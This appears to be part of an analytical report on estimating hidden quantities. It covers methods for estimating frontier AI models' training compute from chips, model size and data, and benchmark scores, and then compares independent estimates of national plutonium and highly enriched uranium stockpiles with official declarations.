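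Spending figures give some idea of how compute is usually split between final training runs and other uses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of the $5 billion, or about 7 percent of the $6.8 billion total. Assuming that all of this spending went into those runs would therefore overestimate their cost about 14-fold.

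The rest of the research money paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models, and trial runs to find problems before the expensive run. OpenAI's spending figures come from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The figures for the last quarter of the year were projections, so the split is approximate.

To find out whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu estimated how much of the research compute spending at two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went to final training runs. Both companies had disclosed that spending when they went public in January 2026, and both had published most of their models. Denain and Wu reversed the hardware formula to estimate what each final run cost. They divided the model's estimated FLOP by the chip's speed and an assumed utilization to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a price of $1.50 to $3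 per chip-hour. Final runs came to 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

These are shares of cost, so they don't translate directly into shares of FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the cost.

An older estimate suggested a much smaller gap. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. They based this on GPT-3, two open models from 2022, and general information about Meta's infrastructure. OpenAI's spending in 2024 was about ten times the cost of its final runs. Part of the difference arises because a company's research budget includes work unrelated to any model it releases. Still, the newer figures suggest that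 a factor of 4 would be too low for at least some companies.

The share also changes over time, so an analyst can't assume that a company that adds chips is using more compute to train its next model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

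Hardware also lasts much longer than a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware that trained GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that its depreciation during the final run, plus electricity, came to only about $40 million. The chips could go on to train other models or serve users, and they don't have to stay with the same developer. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The deal required no change to the building, but anyone who kept counting its chips toward the next Grok would have credited them to the wrong company.

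An analyst can also count too few chips, because one run may use several buildings. According to Patel and Nishball, no single data center building in 2024 had 150 megawatts to spare for a new cluster of 100,000 H100s, so companies were planning to spread such clusters over a campus. Connections between groups of chips are slower than those within a group, so developers give each group its own copy of the model and a different part of the training data. The groups then only have to combine their adjustments to the parameters, which takes much less communication than splitting one copy between them. Google had already trained models this way across several groups of its own chips.

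### A 2026 model: Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the first half of 2026, shows what is left of the method when an analyst knows only the developer's total. Epoch's median for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that Anthropic used 200,000 of these, about a sixth, for a 90-day run:

$$200{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 6.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

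With 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization, the result would be about 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4. This calculation assumes that training used a sixth of the company's chips for 90 days. Both assumptions are reasonable. A sixth is a modest share for the company's most important model, and the Indiana campus alone could have supplied that many chips.

Sam McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. With the same 90 days, 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 33,000 H100-equivalents, less than 3 percent of Anthropic's total. Assuming a sixth of the company's chips would therefore have given an answer at least six times too high for most of its models that year. Mythos may be one of the exceptions, since it was a step up from Anthropic's earlier models.

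Another approach is to scale up from the estimate for an older model. Epoch AI did this for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. It started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at perhaps 1×10²⁵ to 4×10²⁵ FLOP, and reasoned that Opus 4, being larger and newer, had probably taken between 5×10²⁵ and 2×10²⁶. It chose 1.5×10²⁶ and labelled the figure speculative. Doing the same for Mythos would mean guessing a further increase. Anthropic had enough chips for a run of either 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, and the public evidence about its hardware isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

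## Training compute estimated from model size, data and test scores

The amount of arithmetic in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and how much text it processes. An analyst who knows both can estimate the number of operations without knowing anything about the chips. Developers of the largest models usually keep both figures secret, so analysts sometimes work backwards from a model's test scores.

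### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number computed from the text and adds the result to a running total. This forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI breaks it into two calculations for each layer of the model. One finds how the layer's parameters contributed to the error, and the other finds how the layer's input did, so that the correction can continue to the layer before. Each takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four per parameter:

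$$\text{training compute (FLOP)} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Training a model takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6×10²⁴ FLOP. Updating the parameters takes some additional operations, but they add little to the total because updates happen only once per large batch of tokens.

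The factor of six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) puts it between 5 and 8 for language models and uses 6 as the baseline. Attention, the step that compares tokens with one another, adds operations that grow with the length of the text. The table that turns tokens into numbers needs no arithmetic, so counting its parameters inflates the estimate. The rule greatly underestimates compute for models that use the same parameters several times per token.

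Inconsistent units can cause a larger error than any of these. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Epoch AI counts them as two, as chip makers do when they state peak speeds.

### The 2017 Transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Epoch AI uses its larger version to show how to count operations layer by layer:

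| Part of the model | FLOP per token, each | Number | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 2.6×10⁶ | 18 | 0.5×10⁸ |
| Fully connected layers | 1.7×10⁷ | 12 | 2.0×10⁸ |
| Final layer | 6.1×10⁷ | 1 | 0.6×10⁸ |
| Forward pass | | | 3.1×10⁸ |

The researchers trained the model for 300,000 steps with 25,000 tokens in each, or 7.5 billion tokens. The forward and backward passes together take three times as many operations as the forward pass alone:

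$$3 \times 3.1 \times 10^{8} \times 7.5 \times 10^{9} \approx 7 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch's figure for attention looks too low. Each attention layer has 16 "heads" that compare tokens in parallel. Epoch assumes that each head receives 64 numbers per token, but in the published design each head receives all 1,024. Correcting this raises the total to about 9.3×10¹⁸ FLOP. The short rule gives nearly the same total, 9.6×10¹⁸ FLOP (6 × 213 million parameters × 7.5 billion tokens). An error of a third is small for this field, but it shows that a detailed count isn't always more accurate than the short rule.

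### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula must be the number of active parameters, which are the ones that process a given token.

DeepSeek-V3's Chinese developer reported that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who used the total number of parameters would get 6×10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 18 times too high and nearly three times the estimate for GPT-4.

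### When size and data are secret

Counting operations avoids having to guess utilization, but it needs both N and D. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates N indirectly from how accurately a model can reproduce well-known texts, because larger models memorize more. In tests on models of known size, the method gave reliable lower bounds. However, a lower bound on size does not indicate the amount of training data, and the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model may be a small fraction of the total.

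Prices are another clue to a model's size. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, reports that OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token. The notes suggest that the difference reflects GPT-4.5's size, but prices also include a profit margin that outsiders don't know.

An analyst who has only a guess at N can estimate D by assuming the developer chose a sensible number of tokens per parameter. Vladimir Nesov did this for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, as he explains in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. His original guess was 650 billion active parameters, based partly on the cost of serving the model to users. At 120 tokens per parameter, this gives 78 trillion tokens and 3×10²⁶ FLOP.

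Then Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the company's 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov lowered his guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7×10²⁵ FLOP. His estimate of the model's size fell by less than a third, but his compute estimate fell about fourfold. Half of that change comes from the ratio of tokens to parameters and half from size, which enters the calculation twice when the analyst derives D from N.

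### Reading compute from test scores

Models trained with more compute generally do better on tests. Epoch AI has used this relationship to estimate training compute for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose developers disclosed too little for other methods.

Epoch collects scores on several standard tests, or benchmarks, for models whose compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. To estimate a model's undisclosed compute, it finds the compute at which the curve reaches that model's score. Each benchmark gives a separate estimate, and Epoch takes the median.

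For the curve, Epoch used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Old, inefficient models needed more compute to reach a given score, so including them would make the compute estimates for newer models too high.

Epoch tested the method on models with known compute. It left out one model at a time, refitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the omitted model's compute from its scores.

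| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10²⁴ | 4.6×10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10²⁴ | 3.4×10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10²⁴ | 1.5×10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ | 2.6×10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. GPT-4o's estimate is 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, so if it were off by a factor of 5 in either direction, the true figure could be as low as 8×10²⁴ or as high as 1.9×10²⁶ FLOP. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the check covers only models whose developers disclosed enough to calculate their compute. A model from a secretive company with unusually good methods could fall much further from the curve.

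### Why these estimates cannot test the curve

Researchers also want to know how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from better methods. Epoch AI warns them to leave out compute estimates based on benchmark scores, and marks these estimates in its database so that users can remove them. This is because a model whose compute was estimated from a curve relating compute to scores will lie close to that curve, regardless of the compute and methods its developer actually used.

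*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tests whether some developers get better results than others from the same compute. It relates each model's error rate to its training compute, developer and publication date. It calculates compute from model size and data, using token counts collected by hand. If it had estimated compute from test scores instead, any developer's special skill would have shown up as extra compute, and the study would have found little or no secret sauce.

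In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a curve to the eight text-only Llama 3 models and used it to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4. The prediction assumed that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, a figure that did not come from GPT-4.5's scores. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted, which is some evidence that the trend still held, if the tenfold figure is right.

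### Good scores from less compute

Training methods keep improving, so a curve based on older models tends to overestimate the training compute of newer ones. For this reason, Epoch did not apply its curves to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models.

Distillation has a similar effect. A small model that learns from the outputs of a larger one can score far better than its own training compute would suggest. The curve can't show whether a model was distilled, so Epoch has to look for other evidence. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it cites Dario Amodei's statement that no larger or more expensive model was involved in the training. Training on synthetic data, which is text written by another model, causes the same problem even when the developer doesn't call it distillation.

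Reinforcement learning can separate scores from compute even more. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 include pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside their results on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
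|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The models o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Both score higher than GPT-4.5 on the index despite weaker pretraining. An analyst using scores alone would probably conclude that o3 took more training compute than GPT-4.5, even though o3's pretraining was close to GPT-4o's. Epoch does not use its curves for reasoning models.

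Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, while their index of test scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Loss would therefore be a better guide than test scores to pretraining compute, but better training methods also lower loss. Companies measure loss with their own code, so an analyst can't plot different companies' models on one curve.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each new whole-number GPT model had taken roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Extending that pattern from GPT-4's 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP would put GPT-5 at about 2×10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer gives the expected figure as 10²⁷ FLOP.

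OpenAI did not have enough chips to do this comfortably. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 325,000 H100s for 90 days, in 16-bit at 40 percent utilization. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a run of that size would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He called this "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them for its users and its experiments.

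That explains why GPT-5 fell short of the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 even took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. New reinforcement learning techniques then made later training much more productive. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, though its data were limited and the reduction varies by benchmark. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training using the new techniques performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training using older techniques.

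Applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself could have produced an even better model, but Epoch says this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires many experiments and a large supply of good practice tasks, and experiments on a larger model take more time and more chips. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch thinks OpenAI therefore applied as much reinforcement learning as it could to a smaller model by August 2025.

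None of this is direct evidence of GPT-5's size, data or chips. The evidence about GPT-4.5 is better. Estimates based on GPT-4.5's hardware range from 1.2×10²⁶ to 5.6×10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" and needed more than one cluster. Ten times GPT-4's compute is 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP, which is within that range.

If GPT-5 started from a base model about as large as GPT-4o, at 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, its reinforcement learning would have had to use more than four times as much compute as its pretraining to match GPT-4.5's 2.1×10²⁶. In September 2024, reinforcement learning used only 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, but Epoch also cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would have equaled pretraining by May 2025, for a total of about 7.6×10²⁵ FLOP.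 Three more months would have taken the total past GPT-4.5's.

Epoch's conclusion therefore depends on OpenAI having run short of time, tasks or chips for experiments before then. This is plausible enough to make Epoch's ranking more likely than not. The ranking would be much less secure if GPT-4.5 had taken only 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Epoch's earlier list.

Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to keep growing so fast. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If "largest" refers to compute, the prediction was right.

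### What belongs in the total

GPT-5 ranks below GPT-4.5 in training compute when the total covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Most published totals leave out experiments, but they differ on which other stages they include. Epoch's database counts pretraining and the training of any earlier model the developer built on, and it records fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) separately. Wang and colleagues count only the training of the released model.

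A single chart can count training compute differently for different models. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares models using the formula 6 × N × D. Its figure for Limite 1B includes pretraining, distillation and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Its figure for another model, MiniCPM5 2B, includes only one trillion tokens from a middle stage of training, or about 1.2×10²² FLOP, and omits the earlier pretraining. The report's notes disclose these differences, but someone who sees only the chart could easily mistake them for differences in efficiency.

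A model's total training compute is harder to define when the model is built from an earlier one. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most OpenAI models as modifications of one another, descended from a few base models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. If each descendant's total includes the compute used to train its base model, adding up the totals counts the same pretraining several times.

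Synthetic data also raises the question of whether to count the compute of the model that wrote it. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, and reinforcement learning adds 3×10²⁴ FLOP. A larger model, with one trillion active parameters and also trained on 20 trillion tokens, wrote two trillion of the smaller model's training tokens. Writing requires only forward passes, so it uses two operations per parameter per token.

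| What the total includes | Smaller model's training compute |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also reinforcement learning | 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also writing the synthetic data | 1.9×10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also training the larger model | 1.4×10²⁶ FLOP |

The last rule raises the total more than sevenfold and puts the model above the 10²⁶ threshold in California's and New York's laws. Leaving out the larger model's training compute understates how much a developer with no large model to learn from would need to reproduce the smaller one. Still, counting all of that compute toward a single smaller model may seem excessive, especially if the larger model has users of its own.

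The same question applies to McCandlish's statement about Claude. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from the base model behind Claude Mythos. If so, Opus 4.8 could be below 10²⁶ FLOP by Anthropic's count but above it if the count included Mythos.

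## How the nuclear estimates compare with official declarations

Only two countries with nuclear weapons, the United States and Britain, have published totals for their military stocks of both plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). The American government published a history of its plutonium in 1996. It finished a similar history of its HEU, *Striking a Balance*, in 2001 but released it only in 2006, after five years of petitions under the Freedom of Information Act. Britain gave totals for both materials in 1998. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2010) listed China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia as nuclear-armed states that had not declared such totals.

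Estimates and declarations often cover different things. One may give production and the other the remaining stock, or only one may include submarine fuel. The figures in the table have been adjusted to be as comparable as possible. The 1986 estimates are by von Hippel and colleagues at Princeton, and the 1997 estimates are by Albright and colleagues.

| Quantity | Independent estimate | Official figure | Error in the estimate |
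|---|---|---|---|
| US weapon-grade plutonium made by the end of 1984 | 94 t (1986) | 86 t | 9% too high |
| US weapon-grade plutonium in stock at the end of 1984 | 90 ± 7 t (1986) | 78–81 t | 11–15% too high |
| US HEU in or available for weapons | 550 ± 60 t (1986) | about 563 t | 2% too low |
| US HEU of all grades in stock | 749 ± 50 t (1997) | 741 t | 1% too high |
| British weapon-grade plutonium in stock | 3.1 ± 0.5 t (1997) | 3.2–3.5 t | 3–12% too low |
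| British military plutonium of all grades | 11.8 t (1997) | 7.6 t | 55% too high |
| British HEU, including submarine fuel | 13.6 t (1997) | 21.9 t | 38% too low |

### American plutonium

In 1996 the US Department of Energy declared that its production reactors had made 103.4 tonnes of plutonium, of which 90.5 were weapon-grade. The Princeton estimate, which covered production only through 1984, was 94 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. The declared total for the same period, based on the annual figures that Albright and colleagues reprint, is 86.2 tonnes.

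The total hides two errors in opposite directions. For Hanford, the reactors' heat implied about 49 tonnes, slightly less than the 52.6 that the government declared. For Savannah River, where the group had allowed too little for tritium, it estimated about 44 tonnes, but the declared figure is only 33.6. (The 36 tonnes usually given for the site includes production up to 1988.)

The official stock at the end of 1984 has to be worked out from later figures. The government still had 85 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1990s. About 4.3 tonnes of that was produced after 1984, and up to 2.8 tonnes came from blending very pure plutonium with lower grades, though some of this blending took place before 1984. Subtracting the later additions leaves 78 to 81 tonnes, just below the bottom of Princeton's range. The Princeton group allowed 2 tonnes for processing losses, but about 5 tonnes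 of weapon-grade plutonium had gone into waste or was missing from the accounts. Its estimate of 3 tonnes for nuclear tests was close to the declared 3.4.

This was much easier than estimating a secret stockpile. The government had already released the heat output of its reactors, so the group did not have to guess their power or how long they had run. It only had to work out how much plutonium the reactors produced per unit of heat and what else they had made. For Dimona, analysts have to guess all of these.

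The comparison tests the method because the Department of Energy based its declared production figures on measurements at the plants that separated the plutonium, not on the heat data. Some figures it released in December 1993 came from reactor models, but it replaced them six months later.

### American uranium

According to *Striking a Balance*, the United States had 741 tonnes of HEU in September 1996, with an average enrichment of 84 percent. Albright and colleagues had estimated 749 tonnes for the end of 1993, a close match that was due in good part to luck.

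Albright and colleagues started from an official figure, released in 1994, of 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) produced, and subtracted 245 tonnes for naval fuel, reactors, exports, tests and losses. But the 994 tonnes counted some uranium twice, because the plants had taken some of their HEU back in as feed, to enrich it further or dilute it. Albright and colleagues knew about this double counting but could not correct for it. Von Hippel later worked out from *Striking a Balance* that net production was about 850 tonnes. Subtracting the 741 tonnes in stock leaves about 110 tonnes for all other uses, less than half of the 245 tonnes that Albright and colleagues had subtracted.

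They started about 145 tonnes too high and then subtracted about 135 tonnes too much. Part of the 135-tonne difference may come from definitions, since the official stock may include naval fuel that they had subtracted. Some of it was error. For example, they allowed 30 tonnes for processing losses, while the official figure for normal operating losses is about 5 tonnes.

The 1986 estimate of 550 tonnes relied on published enrichment work, not on the 994-tonne figure. Its closest official equivalent is the part of the 1996 stock that the government had not declared excess. The excess was 178 tonnes, with an average enrichment of 62 percent. The remaining 563 tonnes had an average enrichment of about 91 percent.

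The match is only approximate, because some of the excess was weapon-grade uranium that would have been available for weapons in 1986, and some of the other 563 tonnes may be material the plants made for the Navy after 1964. The official figure is still well within the group's margin of 60 tonnes, and the group's 50-tonne allowance for unidentified uses introduced little error.

### Testing the declarations themselves

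A government could publish false figures, so its declarations are worth checking against other evidence. In 2011, von Hippel checked the American declarations against data that the government had released in the 1970s and early 1980s, well before it declared its stocks. He compared the declared plutonium with the heat the reactors had produced, and the declared HEU with the work the enrichment plants had done and the uranium the government had bought.

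He calculated how many separative work units (SWU) each year's declared HEU would have required and compared the result with the plants' published enrichment work. For example, at the peak around 1961, Oak Ridge and Portsmouth together produced HEU containing about 77 tonnes of uranium-235 a year. With 0.3 percent tails, each kilogram of uranium-235 in weapon-grade uranium takes about 214 SWU, so the total would be about 16.5 million SWU a year. The published figures for 1960 to 1962 are between 16 and 16.8 million.

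Von Hippel found a reasonably good match up to about 1964, when the plants began making large amounts of fuel for power reactors. He treated all HEU as two streams to keep the calculation manageable, one enriched to less than 70 percent and one to more. For several years after 1968, this simplification gave an average enrichment above 100 percent for the more enriched stream, which is impossible. In those years the Portsmouth plant was taking back about as much HEU as it produced, and the two-stream calculation was too crude to represent that.

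The check on uranium purchases adds up all the uranium-235 the government bought and asks where it went:

| | Tonnes of uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Bought in natural uranium | 1,800 |
| Left over in the production reactors' fuel cycle | −55 |
| Left over at the enrichment plants | −250 |
| **Used** | **1,495** |
| In HEU | 750 |
| Consumed in production reactors | 100 |
| In tails from making HEU | 550 |
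| In tails from re-enriching reactor fuel | 69 |
| **Required** | **1,469** |

The two totals differ by less than 2 percent. Von Hippel calls this agreement better than anyone should expect given the uncertainties, and his notes support this. The figure of 250 tonnes left at the enrichment plants comes from an official's 1985 statement, adjusted for later production. When he traced what the government later did with this uranium, he could account for only about 200 tonnes, though some of the rest was probably still inside the plants. Using 200 tonnes would widen the gap between the totals from 26 tonnes to 76, or about 5 percent.

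A match within 2 to 5 percent makes a large falsehood in the declaration unlikely. To hide 200 tonnes of HEU, the government would have had to falsify its records of uranium purchases and enrichment work decades earlier, and keep the false figures consistent with each other. The comparison cannot detect a small hidden stock, however, because even the 26-tonne gap equals more than 1,000 significant quantities.

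### Britain

The estimates for Britain are a better test of estimating stockpiles under secrecy, because the government had published almost nothing about its military production when Albright and colleagues made them. In Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary debates, the defence secretary repeated the 1998 totals of 21.9 tonnes of HEU and 7.6 tonnes of plutonium.

Albright and colleagues did well on weapon-grade plutonium. Most of it came from eight reactors at Calder Hall and Chapelcross, which also generated electricity. The reactors' specifications were public, and an obscure IAEA publication from 1971 described how they had run. From these and from conversations with retired officials, the researchers concluded that operators making weapon-grade plutonium had replaced the whole core at a time, after each tonne of fuel had produced 400 megawatt-days of heat. Fuel at that stage contains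 about 0.36 kg of plutonium per tonne. Calder Hall discharged an estimated 29 cores of 127 tonnes each by 1964:

$$29 \times 127 \times 0.36 \approx 1{,}330 \text{ kg}$$

Including Chapelcross and a small amount of later separation, the two sites made about 2.3 tonnes in this period. The first edition of the book, published in 1993, had estimated 3.2 tonnes, but new information on how the reactors had run cut that by more than a quarter. After adding other sources and subtracting losses, tests and exports, the team estimated a stock of 3.1 tonnes at the end of 1995.

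The Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000) gives an audited defence stockpile of 3.51 tonnes in March 1999. That fits the 1998 total of 7.6 tonnes, because the government placed about 4.1 tonnes of surplus plutonium under international safeguards between the two dates (Hansard, 2000). *Military Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium Stocks in Acknowledged Nuclear Weapon States* (Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini, 2015) gives 3.2 tonnes as the part Britain kept for military use. Both figures are within the 1997 margin. The researchers had some inside information, though, from a source who told them that a production run in the late 1980s had yielded "a few hundred kilograms" but less than 600, and they settled on 500.

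The estimate was much less accurate for lower-grade plutonium. It included 8.7 tonnes from Calder Hall and Chapelcross in the military stock, which would have brought the total to 11.8 tonnes instead of the declared 7.6. Part of the difference may be plutonium that the government counted as civil, since Britain had long drawn no clear line between military and civil plutonium.

### American uranium in British stocks

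The British HEU estimate failed for a different reason. Albright and colleagues underestimated how much HEU Britain had acquired. They put the stock available for weapons at 7.8 tonnes, plus or minus 25 percent. According to Hansard, the official figure of 21.9 tonnes includes submarine reactor cores, so a fair comparison adds back the 5.8 tonnes they had subtracted for submarine fuel. That raises their estimate to 13.6 tonnes, which is still far too low. Even with no subtractions, it would have been only 15.1 tonnes, the total they thought Britain had acquired.

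The official figure is a little high. The Institute for Science and International Security's *United Kingdom* page notes that the figure reportedly doesn't subtract the uranium-235 that submarine reactors have used up, probably about a tonne. That explains only a small part of the difference.

Britain's own production is unlikely to explain the rest. Its enrichment plant at Capenhurst made HEU for only a few years, and Hansard's *Highly Enriched Uranium Production* confirms that Britain has made none for defence since 1962. Albright and colleagues estimated Capenhurst's output at 4.4 tonnes. They assumed the plant had run well below capacity before 1959, because Britain was short of weapon-grade uranium then. Even at full capacity throughout, it would have made only about 7 tonnes. At least two-thirds of the declared stock must therefore have come from the United States.

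Britain and the United States agreed in the late 1950s to trade nuclear materials. Britain sent 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 6.7 kg of tritium. In 1986, von Hippel and colleagues estimated that Britain had received 6 tonnes of HEU, plus or minus 3. The US government later put the figure at 6.7 tonnes for the 1960s and 7.5 tonnes up to 1980, both within the range of the 1986 estimate.

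They knew much less about what came later. Britain bought enrichment services from the United States in the 1980s, and from 1987 it exchanged low-enriched uranium from a new plant at Capenhurst for American weapon-grade uranium. The US government decided in 1995 to keep the quantities secret. Albright and colleagues guessed that Britain had received 4 tonnes through the exchange. But the new plant could do an estimated 200,000 SWU a year, enough to trade for about a tonne of weapon-grade uranium if the two sides exchanged equal amounts of enrichment work. The plant worked for the military for about eight years, so Britain could have received about 8 tonnes, twice their figure.

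No study of British enrichment plants would have found this uranium. The same problem could affect estimates for Pakistan, which may have received HEU from China, although Pakistan has had far more time to produce its own.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa built six nuclear weapons from its own HEU, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then declared its HEU to the IAEA and gave inspectors the operating records of its enrichment plant. The IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. The inspectors estimated production from the plant's capacity, as outside analysts do, but they also had the plant's records and could measure the uranium.

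North Korea's declarations have been much less convincing. In 1992 it claimed to have separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, but inspectors' samples contradicted this. In 2008 it declared 31 kg, which IPFM's *Inventories Archives* lists under October of that year. Hecker had estimated that North Korea separated 40 to 50 kg before its first nuclear test in 2006.

If the 31 kg is meant to cover all the plutonium North Korea had separated, it is 9 to 19 kg below Hecker's estimate, or roughly one to two significant quantities. If it excludes plutonium used in the test and lost in processing, the gap is smaller. An estimate based on reactor power could not resolve a difference of this size, since a 20 percent error in power alone would change a 45 kg total by 9 kg.

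### Russia

When a government declares nothing, earlier estimates can only be compared with later ones. In a 1991 report, Thomas Cochran and Robert Norris of NRDC estimated that the Soviet Union had produced 116 tonnes of plutonium by the end of 1990. In a 1993 report, they raised that estimate to 171 tonnes. They now assumed that the reactors had run at 80 percent of capacity instead of 50 percent, but they had not learned of any new reactors.

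Cochran and Norris chose 50 percent to match the 100 to 120 tonnes a Russian source had told them, so the estimate based on it added little independent evidence. They chose 80 percent because the American reactors at Hanford had achieved about that. Albright and colleagues point out that neither percentage came from knowledge of how the Soviet reactors had run.

In 1995 Anatoliy Diakov, a Russian expert who knew more about the reactors, estimated 150 tonnes of plutonium and then cut this to 125. He had learned that operators stopped the reactors six or seven times a year to replace aluminium tubes, and about every five years for a six-month overhaul. He also made a deduction because some of the heat came from HEU rods. Albright and colleagues rejected this deduction, which accounted for two-thirds of the cut. They argued that the rods supplied extra neutrons at the edge of the core and, if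 anything, slightly increased plutonium production. They settled on 145 tonnes produced and 131 tonnes in stock at the end of 1993, each plus or minus 25.

Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini give 128 tonnes for the end of 2014, with a range of 120 to 136, based on IPFM's 2010 report. This is close to the 1997 estimate of 131 tonnes, but it includes about 15 tonnes that Russia produced after 1994. Without that material, the figure is 113 tonnes, which is 18 lower than the 1997 estimate but still within its margin. The newer range is only a third as wide, and outsiders can't tell whether that precision is justified without a Russian declaration.

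In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister for atomic energy, gave something close to an official figure for the country's HEU when he said it had 1,250 tonnes. American and Russian officials challenged this figure, and he did not explain or support it. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini estimate that Russia had 712 tonnes at the end of 2014 and had by then diluted about another 513 tonnes into reactor fuel, for a total of about 1,225 tonnes. Mikhailov may well have been right, though the estimate has a margin of about 100 tonnes.

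### China and India

The estimates for China have gone down and then up. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini put its military plutonium at 1.9 tonnes, well below their institute's 2005 estimate, because new information suggested that the two main production reactors had been less powerful than previously thought. For the Jiuquan reactor, for example, they assumed a power of 100 to 200 MWt in its first decade and 300 to 400 MWt by the early 1980s.

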